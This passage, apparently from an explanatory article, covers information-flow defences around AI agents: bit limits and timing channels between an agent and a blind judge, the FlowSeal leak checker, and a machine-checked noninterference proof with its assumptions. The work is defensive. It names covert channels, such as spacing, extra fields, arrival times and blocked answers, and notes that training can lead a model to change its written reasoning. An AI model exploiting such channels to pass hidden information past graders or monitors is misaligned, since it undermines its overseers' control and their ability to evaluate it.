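- Spaces, extra fields and arrival times carry information too. If the judge can tell to the second when an answer arrived within an hour, the time alone could carry log₂ 3,600, or about 11.8 bits. The release function should build a new record that contains only the letter, and the service should send it at a fixed time.

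The limit measures the amount of information, not its importance. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that asks a source whether a draft may leave the organisation. A reply of "yes" carries very little information but could release confidential data, so the workflow must also check that the source has the authority to approve the release. Likewise, one bit is enough to show whether the agent thinks its answer is right, which may be what the engineers wanted to keep from the judge.

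A fixed format also limits what the judge can grade. It suits multiple-choice questions and numerical answers, but not essays, which have no comparable short form. If the agent writes a program, the service could run it on 20 tests and send the judge only the 20 pass-or-fail results, which carry at most 20 bits. The judge could then score whether the program works, but not whether it is easy to read.

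Another program can examine each release of free text. Shim and colleagues built one called FlowSeal for personal assistants that hold private records. Ordinary code intercepts everything the assistant tries to write or share and, where necessary, uses a language model to compare the text with the protected records. That model doesn't see the assistant's conversation, so an attacker can't use the conversation to stop the check. In their tests, between 0% and 3.3% of the private items leaked. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences they tested.

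A similar check could compare the agent's answer with its reasoning and block answers that repeat too much of it. The threshold would be hard to set, because a correct answer normally repeats the reasoning's conclusion. Blocking also depends on the protected reasoning, so the judge learns something about that reasoning whenever an answer is missing. If training counts a blocked answer as a failure, it can reward the model for changing what it writes in its reasoning, which the blind judge was meant to prevent.

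### What a machine-checked proof covers

All of these methods depend on code that passes labels on correctly. Garby and colleagues checked their proof of noninterference with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The proof covers code that a language model writes during the run. It also covers the software that runs this code and contacts the model, so no programmer had to rewrite the design by hand as a separate, unverified program.

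The proof shows that the labels follow the data even if the model misbehaves, for example by writing hostile code. It assumes that each response comes from a fixed probability distribution that depends only on the conversation so far. A hosted model could break this assumption if it retained information from other conversations. The agent's reasoning might then influence the judge's replies through the hosting company's computers, without appearing in the judge's conversation. The proof also assumes that the engineers label the original data correctly, and its description of a run leaves out how long the run takes.

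As with Smith's definition, a run that never finishes can still reveal something. Garby and colleagues limit the effect this can have on the results of finished runs. If a proportion d₁ of runs fail to finish with one store and d₂ with another, the statistical distance between the two sets of results is at most

(d₁ + d₂) / 2.

Statistical distance here means half the sum of the differences in probability across all possible results. If 2% of the judge's runs never finish with one store and 4% never finish with another, the distance is at most 0.03. If every run finishes, the distance is zero.

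None of this limits what an approved answer reveals. Garby and colleagues prove that a program can relabel untrusted data as trusted without weakening the protection of secrets. When a program instead declassifies secret data, the same theorem guarantees integrity but not the confidentiality of the data released. Engineers still have to limit that release themselves, for example by counting the bits in the answer field.

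The proof also compares runs of one fixed model, so it does not cover training. A contributor to Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's accidents pointed out that training on answers alone can change how a model reasons, and a blind grader does not prevent this.
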